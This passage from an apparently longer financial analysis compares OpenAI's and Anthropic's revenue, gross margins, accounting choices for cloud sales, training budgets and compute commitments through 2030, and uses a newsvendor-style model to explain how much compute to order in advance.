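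The claim that businesses provide a majority of OpenAI's revenue is plausible. OpenAI told Forlini that its annualized revenue from businesses doubled in the third quarter. Its total annualized revenue was about $50 billion at the end of September, so a majority would be at least $25 billion, up from at least $12.5 billion in June.

That leaves at most $25 billion from consumers. To meet the February forecast for 2030, consumer revenue still has to grow at least sixfold, while business products and the API together need less than fivefold growth. These multiples are approximate because the 2026 figures are annualized. Annualized consumer revenue per weekly user was at most about $25, less than half the $55 that the forecast requires.

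On 3 December, the day after the 100-million announcement, Brockman told OpenAI staff in a memo that the number of users would no longer be the company's main measure of success before it goes public, 袁 reports. The new measure would be "time-discounted revenue", which gives priority to work that brings in money soon. In the previous month OpenAI had put ChatGPT Enterprise on Amazon's marketplace, widened its partnership with Salesforce and reversed a decision to stop supplying models to Cursor.

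By December 2026, Anthropic still sold mainly to businesses. OpenAI's users were mainly consumers, but consumers made up a smaller share of its income than of its audience. Businesses were the better source of growth for both companies. It is less clear that they are the surer source of revenue, because they commit to little in advance and move their spending when a better or cheaper model appears. Consumers seem steadier, but most pay nothing, and OpenAI bears the cost of serving them.

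## What it costs each company to serve its customers

Gross margin determines how much of each sale an AI company can put towards training and its other costs.

### From inference cost to gross margin

The table shows how much a company keeps from $100 of AI services sold at OpenAI's adjusted margin for 2025 (33%), Anthropic's margin for that year (about 40%) and the top of OpenAI's forecast for later years (67%).

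| Gross margin | Cost of serving customers ($) | Left for training, staff and the rest ($) | Sales needed to pay for $100 of training ($) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 33% | 67 | 33 | 303 |
| 40% | 60 | 40 | 250 |
| 67% | 33 | 67 | 149 |

The last column is a best case, because it counts all the money left after serving customers as going to training. Even then, a company with a 33% margin has to sell twice as much as one with a 67% margin to pay for the same model.

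To raise its margin from 33% to 67%, a company has to halve what it spends on serving each dollar of sales. Cheaper inference raises the margin only if costs fall faster than prices. If competition cuts the price of $100 of work to $50, the company can spend only $16.50 on that work to reach 67%, a quarter of the original $67.

The difference between the low and high ends of OpenAI's 52% to 67% forecast amounts to $42 billion on 2030 revenue of $280 billion, slightly more than the surplus OpenAI forecast for that year.

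### How both companies missed their 2025 targets

The Information reported both companies' 2025 margins from leaked forecasts. OpenAI's adjusted gross margin fell from 40% in 2024 to 33% in 2025, short of its 46% target, according to The Decoder's summary. Its inference costs quadrupled that year, and some of the extra capacity was expensive because OpenAI bought it at short notice.

These figures are consistent. A 40% margin on 2024 revenue of $3.7 billion implies direct costs of about $2.2 billion. A 33% margin on $13.07 billion implies $8.8 billion, which is 3.9 times as much, on 3.5 times the revenue. At the target margin, direct costs would have been about $7.1 billion, so OpenAI spent $1.7 billion, or 24%, more than its target implied.

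Anthropic's overrun was similar. In December 2025 it expected a gross margin of 40% for the year, ten percentage points below its earlier optimistic forecast, according to two people with knowledge of its finances. Deep News' *Revenue Soars as Anthropic Lowers Gross Margin Forecast* (2026), a retelling of The Information's report, puts the cost of inference for paying customers at 23% above expectations. Anthropic's caution about ordering compute evidently did not help it predict the cost of serving customers.

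Anthropic's 40% margin was still a large improvement on 2024, when its margin was −94%, meaning it spent $194 to serve each $100 of sales.

In January 2026, Anthropic looked less efficient than OpenAI because The Information compared its 40% gross margin with the 46% that OpenAI then expected. But OpenAI's margin, reported in February, was 33%, lower than Anthropic's.

Both companies are trying to lower their costs by relying less on rented Nvidia chips. Deep News reports that Anthropic agreed to buy $21 billion of Google's AI chips and that OpenAI sent the final design of its own inference chip to a manufacturer in January. Rolfes expected no savings from OpenAI's chip before 2027.

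### Whether free users count

About 95% of ChatGPT's weekly users paid nothing in 2025, and OpenAI's adjusted margin includes the cost of serving them. Anthropic's 40% margin excludes the cost of serving free users. The Information calculated that including it would lower the margin to about 38%, a difference of roughly $90 million.

For OpenAI the difference is far larger. Rolfes estimates that free users' inference cost about $2.9 billion, or 22% of its 2025 revenue.

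| Gross margin, 2025 | Free users included | Free users left out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | 33% | about 55% |
| Anthropic | about 38% | 40% |

OpenAI therefore trails Anthropic by five points if free users are included and leads by about 15 if they aren't. The lead is uncertain because Rolfes doesn't show how PitchBook arrived at $2.9 billion.

At a total of $2.9 billion, OpenAI's free users cost a little over $3 each in 2025, while advertising probably brought in less than $1 per free user in 2026. If OpenAI reached its old forecast of $15 per free user in 2030 and the cost stayed near $3, each free user would bring in about $12 more than they cost.

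PitchBook's note also gives a much larger cost of $78 to $89 a month to serve each paying user. This is misleading because it divides all of OpenAI's operating costs, including research, among 55 million subscribers. At a 33% gross margin and the note's own estimate of $33 to $40 in monthly revenue per subscriber, the direct cost is $22 to $27 a month, which still includes the cost of serving free ChatGPT users.

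### One sale recorded three ways

When a business buys an AI model through a cloud marketplace, the cloud company keeps part of the payment. Under American accounting rules, the company that controls the service delivered to the customer is the "principal" and records the full price as revenue. If the AI company is not the principal, it records only what it receives.

Anthropic considers itself the principal for sales through cloud companies. It records the full price as revenue and the cloud company's cut as a sales and marketing expense, according to a report by The Information quoted by the newsletter writer Parekh in *AI*. OpenAI treats Microsoft as the principal for sales through Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, because Microsoft controls that service and has rights to OpenAI's technology. OpenAI records only its 20% share of those sales. On a $1 sale, OpenAI counts about 20 cents and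 Anthropic counts the whole dollar, according to Futurum Group.

That example reflects differences in both the companies' accounting and their deals with partners. The next table keeps the deal the same and changes only the accounting. A customer pays $100, the cloud company keeps $30, and the AI company spends $20 on inference. The $30 figure is made up.

| | Full price, partner's cut in marketing | Full price, partner's cut as a direct cost | Price after partner's cut |
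| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Revenue ($) | 100 | 100 | 70 |
| Direct costs ($) | 20 | 50 | 20 |
| **Gross margin** | **80%** | **50%** | **71%** |
| Marketing costs ($) | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| Left over ($) | 50 | 50 | 50 |

The company ends up with $50 under every method, but its gross margin can be 80%, 71% or 50%. Anthropic uses the method in the first column, which gives the highest revenue and the highest margin.

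### OpenAI's complaint about Anthropic's revenue

OpenAI has complained that Anthropic's method inflates its revenue. In the example, the method adds $30 to the $70 Anthropic would record after the partner's cut. A person cited by The Information said Anthropic considers the cloud companies distributors that don't control the delivery of its models. The Information concluded that both companies follow the accounting rules and that their contracts differ. Futurum Group also calls both positions defensible.

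In spring 2026, which company looked larger could depend on whether revenue was counted before or after cloud partners took their cut. Anthropic's annualized revenue passed $30 billion in early April, while OpenAI's had been about $25 billion in February. Cloud marketplaces supplied 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of the year, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google's $10 Billion Option* (2026). If the partners kept a third of that, Anthropic's annualized revenue after their cut would also have been about $25 billion.

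By autumn, accounting differences could no longer explain Anthropic's lead in revenue. Anthropic reported $17.0 billion for the third quarter, while OpenAI told investors its revenue was $10 billion, according to The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter*. Assuming marketplaces still supplied 48% of Anthropic's sales, subtracting its partners' share would reduce its revenue to OpenAI's level only if the partners kept about 85% of what marketplace customers paid.

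Recording its Azure sales in full would not have added much to OpenAI's 2025 revenue either. The Information could not work out the effect, but the leaked accounts now allow an estimate. Cape Fear Advisors reports that $303 million of OpenAI's 2025 revenue came from Microsoft. If all of that was OpenAI's 20% share of Azure sales, customers paid Microsoft about $1.5 billion. Recording the full amount would have added $1.2 billion, or 9%, to OpenAI's revenue, and Microsoft's 80% would have appeared as a cost.

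Anthropic used the same method in its prospectus, which includes audited accounts for 2025. The filing also showed how much the method matters, since marketplaces had supplied only 11% of revenue in 2023. But the two companies' figures still aren't directly comparable, because investors need to know how much each company's partners keep and OpenAI has yet to publish accounts.

### Microsoft's share of OpenAI's revenue

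OpenAI also pays Microsoft 20% of its revenue, separate from the 20% OpenAI receives on Azure sales. OpenAI records its revenue before deducting this payment, which would have been about $2.6 billion in 2025.

Most of the $2.6 billion revenue share appears to be included in OpenAI's cost of revenue. OpenAI paid Microsoft $17.2 billion that year, including $10.59 billion for research and development. According to Cape Fear Advisors, about 81% of OpenAI's cost of revenue, or $6.1 billion, also went to Microsoft. That leaves only about $0.5 billion of the payments for all other expenses, which is too little to cover the revenue share.

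Anthropic counts its partners' share of sales as a marketing expense, so a fair comparison should exclude Microsoft's share from OpenAI's direct costs. Doing so raises OpenAI's 2025 gross margin from the audited 43% to about 63%.

The April 2026 deal capped these payments at $38 billion through 2030. Without the cap, OpenAI would have paid $108 billion to $135 billion, according to Rolfes. The ends of that range match 20% of the five-year revenue OpenAI forecast in autumn 2025 and February 2026. Under the July forecast of $840 billion, the uncapped payments would be $168 billion. The cap would then save OpenAI about $130 billion, well above the $97 billion at the top of PitchBook's range.

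Under the February forecasts, OpenAI reaches the cap during 2028 and then keeps the 20% of revenue that would have gone to Microsoft until the end of 2030. Rolfes argues that OpenAI could not become profitable in 2030 without this. Microsoft's 20% share of that year's forecast revenue of $280 billion would be $56 billion, more than the forecast surplus of $39 billion.

But OpenAI forecast that surplus two months before it agreed to the cap. If the forecast assumed that OpenAI would keep paying the full 20%, the company already expected positive cash flow in 2030 on the old terms. PitchBook's argument works only if the forecast assumed lower payments, which is possible if talks were already under way. In either case, as Rolfes also warns, nobody has disclosed what OpenAI will pay after 2030.

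The gross margin that PitchBook thinks OpenAI needs to stop burning cash rises from 42% on revenue of $100 billion to 54% on $30 billion. The published results all fit one formula:

free cash flow = (gross margin − 37%) × revenue − $5 billion

At a 54% margin, $30 billion of revenue leaves $5.1 billion after all the costs that grow with sales, just enough to cover the $5 billion of costs that don't. Below a 37% margin, each extra dollar of sales increases the loss, so Rolfes concludes that OpenAI can't become profitable by increasing sales at a 33% margin.

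With revenue of $30 billion, the formula allows about $16 billion for everything except serving customers. OpenAI planned to spend $32 billion on training alone in 2026, so with that revenue it would burn cash even if inference were free.

### What Anthropic's 80% margin leaves out

By September 2026 Anthropic's gross margin was above 80% before deducting training costs and the revenue it shares with distribution partners, according to The Irish Times' *Anthropic tells investors it will be profitable for second straight quarter* (2026). After the prospectus came out, *Why Anthropic's 85% Margin Is a Reality Check for Skeptics*, a newsletter by Palazzolo at The Information, put the margin at 85% in its title. An 85% margin is consistent with the $2.4 billion Anthropic spent on serving customers in the first half of the year, which was 15% of its $16.3 billion revenue.

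Anthropic had expected margins above 70% by 2027 and 77% by 2028, so it seems to have passed both targets early, though it still had an operating loss in that half-year.

| Of each $100 of revenue | OpenAI, 2025 | Anthropic, first half of 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Serving customers | 37 | 15 |
| Microsoft's revenue share | 20 | – |
| Research and development | 147 | 60 |
| Sales, marketing and administration | 56 | 30, including partners' cuts |
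| **Operating loss** | **160** | **4** |

The figures are rounded, and OpenAI's first two rows depend on the estimate above of Microsoft's share. Anthropic's research figure is from Kahn, who described the $9.7 billion as spending on computing and infrastructure. It probably also includes researchers' pay and other costs, because Anthropic's entire compute and infrastructure expense for the period was $8.9 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). If so, research's share of Anthropic's compute was closer to three-quarters than to the 80% that Kahn's figures imply.

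If partners kept 30% of marketplace sales, as in the invented example, they received about $2.3 billion. Counting that as a direct cost would reduce Anthropic's margin from 85% to 71%.

The rise in Anthropic's margin from 40% in 2025 to 85% is surprisingly steep. A 40% margin on $4.5 billion of sales implies direct costs of about $2.7 billion in 2025. In the first half of 2026, those costs ran at an annual pace of $4.8 billion, less than twice the 2025 level, while revenue ran at seven times its 2025 level. More efficient models and fuller use of its servers could explain much of this. The two margins may also be based on different costs, because the 40% is calculated after subtracting unspecified "other costs" of selling its products as well as inference.

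Gross margin also depends on how a company splits its computing costs between research and serving customers, which often use the same chips. Counting more of those costs as research raises the margin without reducing total spending.

### Revenue per dollar of compute

The prospectus includes a measure that avoids this problem. "Compute efficiency" is Anthropic's revenue divided by all its compute and infrastructure costs, including training (Tully, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*). The early 2025 figure below comes from Lorica (2026, *Anthropic's IPO*) and the latest from Sacra. The figure for the first quarter of 2026 is calculated from the half-year total.

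| Quarter | Revenue per $1 of compute | Compute as a share of revenue |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First quarter of 2025 | $0.40 | 251% |
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | just under $0.70 | about 147% |
| First quarter of 2026 | about $1.40 | about 72% |
| Second quarter of 2026 | $2.08 | 48% |
| Third quarter of 2026 | $1.72 | 58% |

In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's revenue was nearly 15 times what it was a year earlier, while its compute costs were four times as high (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue*). This makes the improvement in its gross margin more believable, because moving costs between research and serving customers cannot change total compute costs.

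In June, PitchBook used compute data to estimate Anthropic's second-quarter gross margin at about 44%, which was too low. Anthropic spent 48% of its revenue that quarter on compute, including training, so its margin would have been 52% even if all of that spending had counted as a cost of serving customers. PitchBook had probably counted training as a direct cost and expected lower sales, though also subtracting partners' cuts could produce a figure near 44%.

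*Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic attributes the improvement to revenue growing faster than the cost of capacity it had committed to in advance. That cost was largely fixed while sales grew, and such gains can reverse when new capacity arrives. In the third quarter, revenue per dollar of compute fell after Anthropic bought expensive short-term capacity.

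OpenAI probably earned more revenue per dollar spent on compute than Anthropic did in 2025. It paid Microsoft about $14.6 billion, excluding the revenue share, and earned 90 cents of revenue for each of those dollars. The true figure is lower because OpenAI also rented compute from other suppliers. Anthropic earned about 62 cents per dollar that year, so its large advantage on this measure seems to date from 2026.

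### OpenAI's latest figures

OpenAI's latest reported gross margin appears to be 33%, for 2025. Rolfes also used 33% for the first quarter of 2026, but that seems to be the 2025 margin carried forward.

Third-quarter revenue rose by a little over $3 billion, or nearly half, to $10 billion, while the operating loss grew from $10.1 billion to $10.9 billion, according to Landymore. Total costs therefore rose by about $4 billion, to $20.9 billion. The extra cost could be inference, training or something else, so these results give only a rough idea of how the cost of serving customers has changed.

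At a 33% margin, serving customers would have cost OpenAI $6.7 billion in the quarter. At 52%, the bottom of its forecast range, it would have cost $4.8 billion. In either case, more than two-thirds of OpenAI's costs would have been for other things. Even if serving customers had cost nothing, OpenAI would still have lost at least $4 billion.

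## How much computing power to buy, and how early

OpenAI and Anthropic each had to decide how much to spend on training and how far ahead to sign contracts for compute. These decisions are separate, because a company can train very large models on chips it rents by the month, or sign ten-year contracts for capacity that mostly serves customers. In the forecasts from early 2026, training budgets account for most of the difference in cash burn between the two companies. The contracts matter most if sales fall short of the forecasts.

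### What each company planned to spend on training

The Decoder reports that in February 2026 OpenAI planned to spend $32 billion on training that year, about $65 billion in 2027 and a total of nearly $440 billion through 2030. That total is two-thirds of the $665 billion it expected to spend on training and running its models.

Anthropic reportedly forecast in January that it would spend about $12 billion on training and $7 billion on inference in 2026, and more than $100 billion on training through 2029. These figures come only from second-hand accounts of the leaked documents.

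| Forecasts from early 2026 | OpenAI | Anthropic |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Training in 2026 ($ billion) | 32 | 12 |
| Revenue in 2026 ($ billion) | 30 | 18 |
| Training as a share of revenue | 107% | 67% |
| Longer-term training budget ($ billion) | nearly 440 through 2030 | over 100 through 2029 |

Anthropic spent about $18.8 billion on compute in the first nine months of 2026, nearly all of the $19 billion it had reportedly budgeted for the whole year. But its revenue in those months was $33.2 billion, so compute spending was 57% of revenue, rather than the 106% its plan had implied.

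The gap between the two companies' training budgets widens in later years. In January, Anthropic forecast revenue of $18 billion in 2026, $55 billion in 2027 and $148 billion in 2029. If revenue in 2028 is halfway between the 2027 and 2029 figures, the four-year total is about $320 billion, and training takes a little under a third of it. OpenAI planned to spend about 80% of its revenue on training over the same four years, assuming it spread its training budget for 2028 to 2030 evenly.

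The next table shows how OpenAI's February forecast would change if training took a third of revenue and forecast sales stayed the same. The revenue figures for 2028 and 2029 are the earlier estimates.

| Year ($ billion) | Revenue | Training as planned | Training at a third of revenue | Cash flow as planned | Cash flow with less training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2026 | 30 | 32 | 10 | −25 | −3 |
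| 2027 | 62 | 65 | 21 | −57 | −13 |
| 2028 | about 120 | about 115 | 40 | −85 | −10 |
| 2029 | about 185 | about 115 | 62 | −51 | +2 |

If OpenAI cut its training budget this much, its cash burn over the four years would fall from $218 billion to about $24 billion, and its cash flow would turn positive in 2029, a year early. It would probably also lose sales. But Anthropic was forecasting very fast growth on the smaller budget, so the two companies disagreed about how much training a given level of sales requires.

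### OpenAI's $1.4 trillion, $600 billion and $750 billion

Reports give at least six totals for OpenAI's compute, and they measure different things.

| Total ($ billion) | When reported | What it covers | Period |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1,400 | late 2025 | Announced infrastructure deals | about eight years |
| 600 | February 2026 | Planned compute spending | through 2030 |
| 665 | February 2026 | Training and running models | through 2030 |
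| 750 | July 2026 | Planned compute spending | through 2030 |
| 856 | September 2026, from a July presentation | Compute and infrastructure | 2026–2030 |
| 614 | November 2026 | Outside estimate of payments under disclosed contracts | through 2030 |

Ghaffary wrote in February 2026 that OpenAI had said it was committed to more than $1.4 trillion of infrastructure "in the coming years" but was now telling investors it planned to spend about $600 billion by 2030. That looks like a cut of more than half, and according to Stan the lower figure was presented as a moderation.

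Most of the drop probably comes from the shorter period. Large compute contracts start small and grow as data centres open, so much of an eight-year total falls in the last three years. The best evidence is an estimate by Mark Moerdler, an analyst at the research firm Bernstein. *伯恩斯坦：OpenAI 至 2030 年算力基础设施支出或达 6140 亿美元* (杨, 2026) summarises it in Chinese. Moerdler added up the contracts OpenAI had disclosed, assumed all of them would run on schedule, and got $614 billion through 2030. Annual payments would peak at $184 billion in 2031. OpenAI could therefore have given investors a figure of $600 billion without cancelling anything.

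The rest of the $1.4 trillion is harder to account for. OpenAI would have to pay about $800 billion between 2031 and 2033, or more than $265 billion a year, far above Bernstein's peak. Some of the announced deals may never have become firm contracts, or the total may have included what OpenAI's partners would spend on buildings.

OpenAI was increasing its planned spending through 2030 when it gave the lower number. Its autumn 2025 forecasts imply total payments of about $600 billion for 2026 to 2030, including staff and marketing, and its February forecasts imply about $860 billion. The lower number therefore reflects a change of definition, and perhaps some trimming of plans for after 2030, but no cut in planned spending before then.

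The $750 billion figure is older than some December articles make it look. The Wall Street Journal reported it on 22 July, and The New York Times repeated it in September, according to 鲍 and 张, in *报道：OpenAI预计2030年算力支出7500亿美元*. Hess (2026), in *OpenAI compute spending to reportedly rise from US$600B to US$750B*, describes it as projected spending, but by December, Radar Digital's *OpenAI expects to burn US$ 45 billion in cash in 2026* (2026) was calling it "commitments". If Bernstein's estimate is right, disclosed contracts cover only $614 billion of it. OpenAI could drop the other $136 billion more easily, unless it has signed unannounced contracts.

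OpenAI's July presentation gave $856 billion. Stan calculates that this is 43% more than the February figure of $600 billion, but warns that the categories may differ. He is probably comparing July's broader total with February's narrower one. The broader total was 11% above the narrower one in February ($665 billion against $600 billion) and 14% above it in July ($856 billion against $750 billion). Over those five months, the narrower total rose 25% and the broader one rose 29%.

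### A simple ordering model

A simplified example with invented numbers shows how a company might decide how much compute to order before it knows demand. It is a version of the newsvendor problem, in which a newspaper seller chooses how many copies to buy each morning.

Compute costs 1 per unit if the company orders it early, and the company loses that 1 on each unit that sits idle. If demand exceeds the order, the company buys the rest at the last minute for 1.5 per unit, so each of those units costs an extra 0.5.

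Let F be the probability that the order covers demand. One more unit will sit idle with probability F, which wastes 1. With probability 1 − F the company will need it, which saves 0.5. The company should keep adding units until the two sides balance:

F × 1 = (1 − F) × 0.5

F = 0.5 / (0.5 + 1) = 1/3

The best order therefore covers demand only one time in three. Suppose demand is equally likely to be anywhere from 20 to 50 units, a range borrowed from the one Amodei gave for Anthropic's 2026 revenue in billions of dollars. The company should then order 30 units. Ordering 35, the average demand, would raise the expected cost of ordering too much or too little from 5 to about 5.6.

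The answer changes a lot with the assumptions:

| Assumption | Chance that the order covers demand | Best order |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Last-minute compute costs 0.5 extra | 33% | 30 |
| The same, but idle compute is worth 0.5 for research | 50% | 35 |
| No last-minute compute, and each unit used earns 3 | 67% | 40 |
| The same, but the company must limit its risk of bankruptcy | 43% | 33 |
| Last-minute compute is available, and compute creates demand | 67% | 50 |

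In this version, the company can't buy compute at the last minute, so it loses the sale when it runs short. At Amodei's ratio of $3 of revenue for each $1 of compute that serves customers, a missing unit costs twice its price in lost profit, so F is 2 / (2 + 1), or two-thirds. F always equals the gross margin here. A company with OpenAI's 33% margin for 2025 should order 30 units, and one with Anthropic's 85% margin for the first half of 2026 should order about 46. Anthropic's rising margins gave it a reason to order more, even if its managers were as cautious as before.

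*Bankruptcy.* Suppose the company has cash to cover 10 idle units and would go bankrupt if it had more than 10 idle. Its managers accept a 10% risk of bankruptcy. Demand has a 10% chance of falling below 23 units, so they can order at most 33, even though they would order 40 if they could ignore bankruptcy. Enough cash to cover one more idle unit would let them order one more.

An extra unit of compute might improve the model or prevent outages, and so win new customers. Suppose it wins customers who need 0.2 of a unit and pay 0.6. If the company has idle capacity, their payments reduce the extra unit's net cost to 0.4. If it is short, the unit saves 0.5 as before and also brings in 0.3 after the cost of serving the new customers at the last-minute price. F is then 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.4), or two-thirds. The best order rises to 50 units, because ordering that many adds 10 units to demand. If each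 unit won customers who needed a third of a unit and paid at the same rate, their payments would cover the unit's whole cost, and the company should order enough for the highest possible demand.

Amodei's argument for caution matches the bankruptcy case, while Friar's argument that sales follow compute matches the last case. Both can be right about the arithmetic, but they disagree about how many customers an extra data centre wins and how easily a company could survive one that goes unused.

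### Buying late in 2026

Anthropic ran short of compute in 2026 and had to buy more at the last minute. In the third quarter, short-term contracts made up $5.0 billion of its $9.9 billion compute bill, according to *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), a close reading of the updated prospectus. The other $4.9 billion was less than the $5.6 billion it had spent on all compute in the second quarter, so Anthropic was probably already relying on short-term contracts by then.

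In the first case of the model, a company that orders 30 units and faces the highest possible demand buys 40% of its compute late. Anthropic bought about half of its compute late, which suggests that demand exceeded anything it had planned for. Its annualized revenue had reached $71 billion by the start of October, well above the $50 billion top of Amodei's range.

The filing says short-term compute "currently costs significantly more" than comparable compute under multiyear contracts, but Nolan and others who quote it don't give the exact premium. If the premium were 13%, buying the same compute under multiyear contracts would have saved about $570 million, enough to erase the quarter's operating loss. At the model's 50% premium, it would have saved about $1.7 billion. Anthropic also blamed the loss on $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for matching employees' donations, so late buying was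 only one cause.

Much of the late compute probably came from SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, which also rents out AI data centres. SpaceX earned $5.03 billion in the third quarter from a customer it did not name. Bloomberg reported that the customer was Anthropic. Cape Fear Advisors notes that this is close to the $5.0 billion, although neither company's filing connects the two figures.

SpaceX's prices look very high. Under the first contract, signed in May, Anthropic pays $1.25 billion a month. *Anthropic's S-1* (Smalera, 2026) describes the capacity as 300 megawatts, with more than 220,000 Nvidia chips. That is $50 billion a year per gigawatt, five times the $10 billion Patel used in his interview with Amodei. The true premium is probably smaller, because inter.capital reports that the contract also covers a second cluster of chips.

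The short-term contracts were still better than having no compute to buy. Anthropic added $5.4 billion of quarterly revenue between the second and third quarters, and without those contracts it would have had to turn customers away or take chips from research. Its cautious ordering worked because suppliers had spare capacity to rent. If every AI company orders cautiously and demand surges, they will all look for last-minute compute at once and may not find it.

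OpenAI orders computing power more aggressively, but it ran short in 2025 and apparently again in 2026. 鲍 and 张 report that an unnamed person told The New York Times in September that OpenAI was still very short of compute.

OpenAI's autumn results are also weak evidence on whether compute creates its own demand. The company burned $3.7 billion in the first quarter, according to 杨, but expected to burn $45 billion over the year, which implies an average of nearly $14 billion in each remaining quarter. 杨 names compute contracts and hardware development as the main causes. Third-quarter revenue rose by nearly half, which is consistent with Friar's argument. Annualized revenue then stopped growing, and by the end of November it was about 20% below OpenAI's internal target, Forlini reports.

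Forlini's article partly blames the poor reception of GPT-6.2. Extra compute had not guaranteed a model that customers liked. But two months is a short time, and OpenAI may be using some of the new capacity to train models it hasn't released yet.

### Contract terms, suppliers and chips

Anthropic's contracts with the three large cloud companies last seven to ten years and are "take-or-pay", meaning it has to pay a minimum whether or not it uses the capacity. The table combines figures from *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) with Zinner's account of the exit terms.

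| Supplier | Amount ($ billion) | Runs until | How Anthropic can leave |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Google | at least 121.3 | July 2033 | Only after a serious breach by Google |
| Amazon | at least 110.0 | April 2036 | Only after a serious breach by Amazon |
| Microsoft | at least 44.9 | June 2033 | After a serious breach, or for capacity Microsoft has not delivered |
| SpaceX | up to 120.5 | 2029 | On 90 days' notice after early 2027 |

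The three cloud minimums total about $34 billion a year if spread evenly over the contracts. The SpaceX contract, Anthropic's most flexible, will also be its largest by annual cost, at about $37 billion a year once SpaceX has delivered all the capacity. Anthropic expects that to happen in December 2026.

SpaceX can also end the agreements on 90 days' notice. Cape Fear Advisors calculates that one agreement could end by early April 2027 and the other by the end of May. Full SpaceX capacity costs about $9.3 billion a quarter, nearly as much as Anthropic's entire compute bill in the third quarter of 2026. If compute is scarce next spring and SpaceX finds a better use for its chips, Anthropic could lose a large part of its capacity before it has a replacement.

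Some of that replacement is uncertain, because about $213.8 billion of Anthropic's commitments are in arrangements that a party can terminate or that depend on conditions, such as a supplier raising money or getting a permit. $34.9 billion of a deal with the cloud company Lambda, for instance, depends on Lambda securing a lease on its building. In October Musk wrote that debt markets had almost entirely closed to companies that depend on AI data centres. He isn't neutral, because he rents out competing capacity, but several of Anthropic's smaller suppliers do need to borrow.

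It isn't clear whether the $213.8 billion includes payments for SpaceX capacity. Anthropic expects only $4.3 billion of the total to fall due by September 2027, but keeping the SpaceX capacity for three months that summer would cost more than twice that amount.

Less is public about OpenAI's terms than about Anthropic's. 杨 cites Bernstein's figures for OpenAI's largest contracts: about $300 billion with Oracle, $250 billion with Microsoft and $138 billion with Amazon, usually over five to eight years. A contract with the cloud company CoreWeave is worth up to $22.4 billion but guarantees no minimum. OpenAI generally pays as suppliers deliver capacity, so late data centres would delay its bills. 鲍 and 张 report that most of Oracle's 6 gigawatts is still under development. OpenAI has not published cancellation terms like those in Anthropic's prospectus, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the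 $614 billion it could avoid paying.

Both companies spread their orders over several kinds of chips. Anthropic uses Google's TPUs, Amazon's Trainium chips and graphics chips from Nvidia and AMD, according to Forlini (2026) in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*. Anthropic spent years building software that assigns each job to a suitable chip. This software makes it easier to buy compute late, because Anthropic can use whatever a supplier has available.

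OpenAI has ordered 2 gigawatts of Trainium capacity from Amazon and is developing its own chip, Jalapeno, with Broadcom. Broadcom plans to install 1.3 gigawatts of Jalapeno chips in its 2027 financial year. OpenAI also plans to buy chips from Cerebras, as The Information reported in *OpenAI to Spend More Than $20 Billion on Cerebras Chips*. Anthropic may eventually have its own chip too, according to The Information's *Anthropic in Talks With Samsung to Manufacture Custom AI Chip*.

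### Ordering the building before the chips

Anthropic also has a programme, Anthropic Direct, that lets it reserve data-centre space early but delay its chip orders until its needs are, in the prospectus's words, "more certain". Partners secure the land, power and buildings, and Anthropic leases the chips inside. Its rent over the five-year leases comes to $125.2 billion before interest, Forlini reports.

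The ordering model shows why this helps. Suppose a unit of space costs 0.2, the chips to fill it cost 0.8, and the company can wait to order chips until it knows demand. Each unit of unused space then wastes only 0.2, while each unit of shortage still costs an extra 0.5. F becomes 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.2), or 71%, so the company should reserve space for about 41 units, up from 30.

The split between 0.2 and 0.8 is invented, and the real benefit is smaller because chips also take time to arrive. Anthropic says it will use the new sites to replace short-term compute with cheaper long-term capacity. If that works, it will pay less for each unit of compute but find it harder to cut its bill when demand falls.

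### How far Anthropic has moved towards OpenAI's approach

Anthropic filed *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) a week after its first prospectus. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) breaks down the $895.4 billion in commitments.

| Anthropic's commitments | $ billion |
| --- | --- |
| Due in the year to September 2027 | 69.8 |
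| Due from October 2027 to the end of 2030 (by subtraction) | 377.7 |
| Due later, nearly all by 2045 | 447.9 |
| **Total** | **895.4** |

The total leaves out another $150 billion to $175 billion that Anthropic expects to pay under agreements with no fixed price. Much of that is probably for Google TPUs due for delivery between 2028 and 2031. The October estimates, including the $750 billion that Kahn reported, appear to cover this extra capacity, so subtracting them from $895.4 billion wouldn't show how much Anthropic added. Its commitments were still growing, though, as Rijo reports that the minimum it owed Google rose from $114.5 billion to $121.3 billion between the two filings.

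Anthropic's spending on computing power now looks much closer to OpenAI's in size. What it spent in the first nine months of 2026 and its commitments through 2030 total about $466 billion, roughly three-quarters of Bernstein's estimate for OpenAI. Anthropic also depends on growth to pay for it. "We must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly," Anthropic warns in its prospectus. Kahn reports that the company is trying to reduce the risk by offering business customers discounts for signing multiyear contracts with minimum payments.

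But Anthropic made most of these commitments after its sales had grown. Its commitments through 2030 were 5.5 times its October annualized revenue of $81 billion. Bernstein's figure of $614 billion for OpenAI is about 12 times that company's annualized revenue of $50 billion.

A harsher comparison is to assume that neither company's sales ever grow again. At October's pace, Anthropic would take in about $344 billion by the end of 2030. It would owe $447.5 billion for its commitments and about $79 billion for other costs, excluding payments in shares and non-cash donations, if those costs stayed at their third-quarter level. The shortfall of roughly $182 billion is less than the $264 billion of liquidity it had after its share sale. Anthropic could pay its bills until 2031 even if revenue averaged $62 billion a year, nearly a quarter below October's pace. Payments for the extra TPUs could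 use up much of that cushion.

OpenAI could not do the same. If its revenue were $50 billion a year from 2027 to 2030, it would have $330 billion to spend, including its reported $130 billion of cash. Based on Bernstein's estimate, it would still owe more than $500 billion in contract payments over those four years, even if everything it pays out in 2026 goes on compute. Unless it could delay or cancel contracts, OpenAI would be at least $170 billion short before paying its staff.

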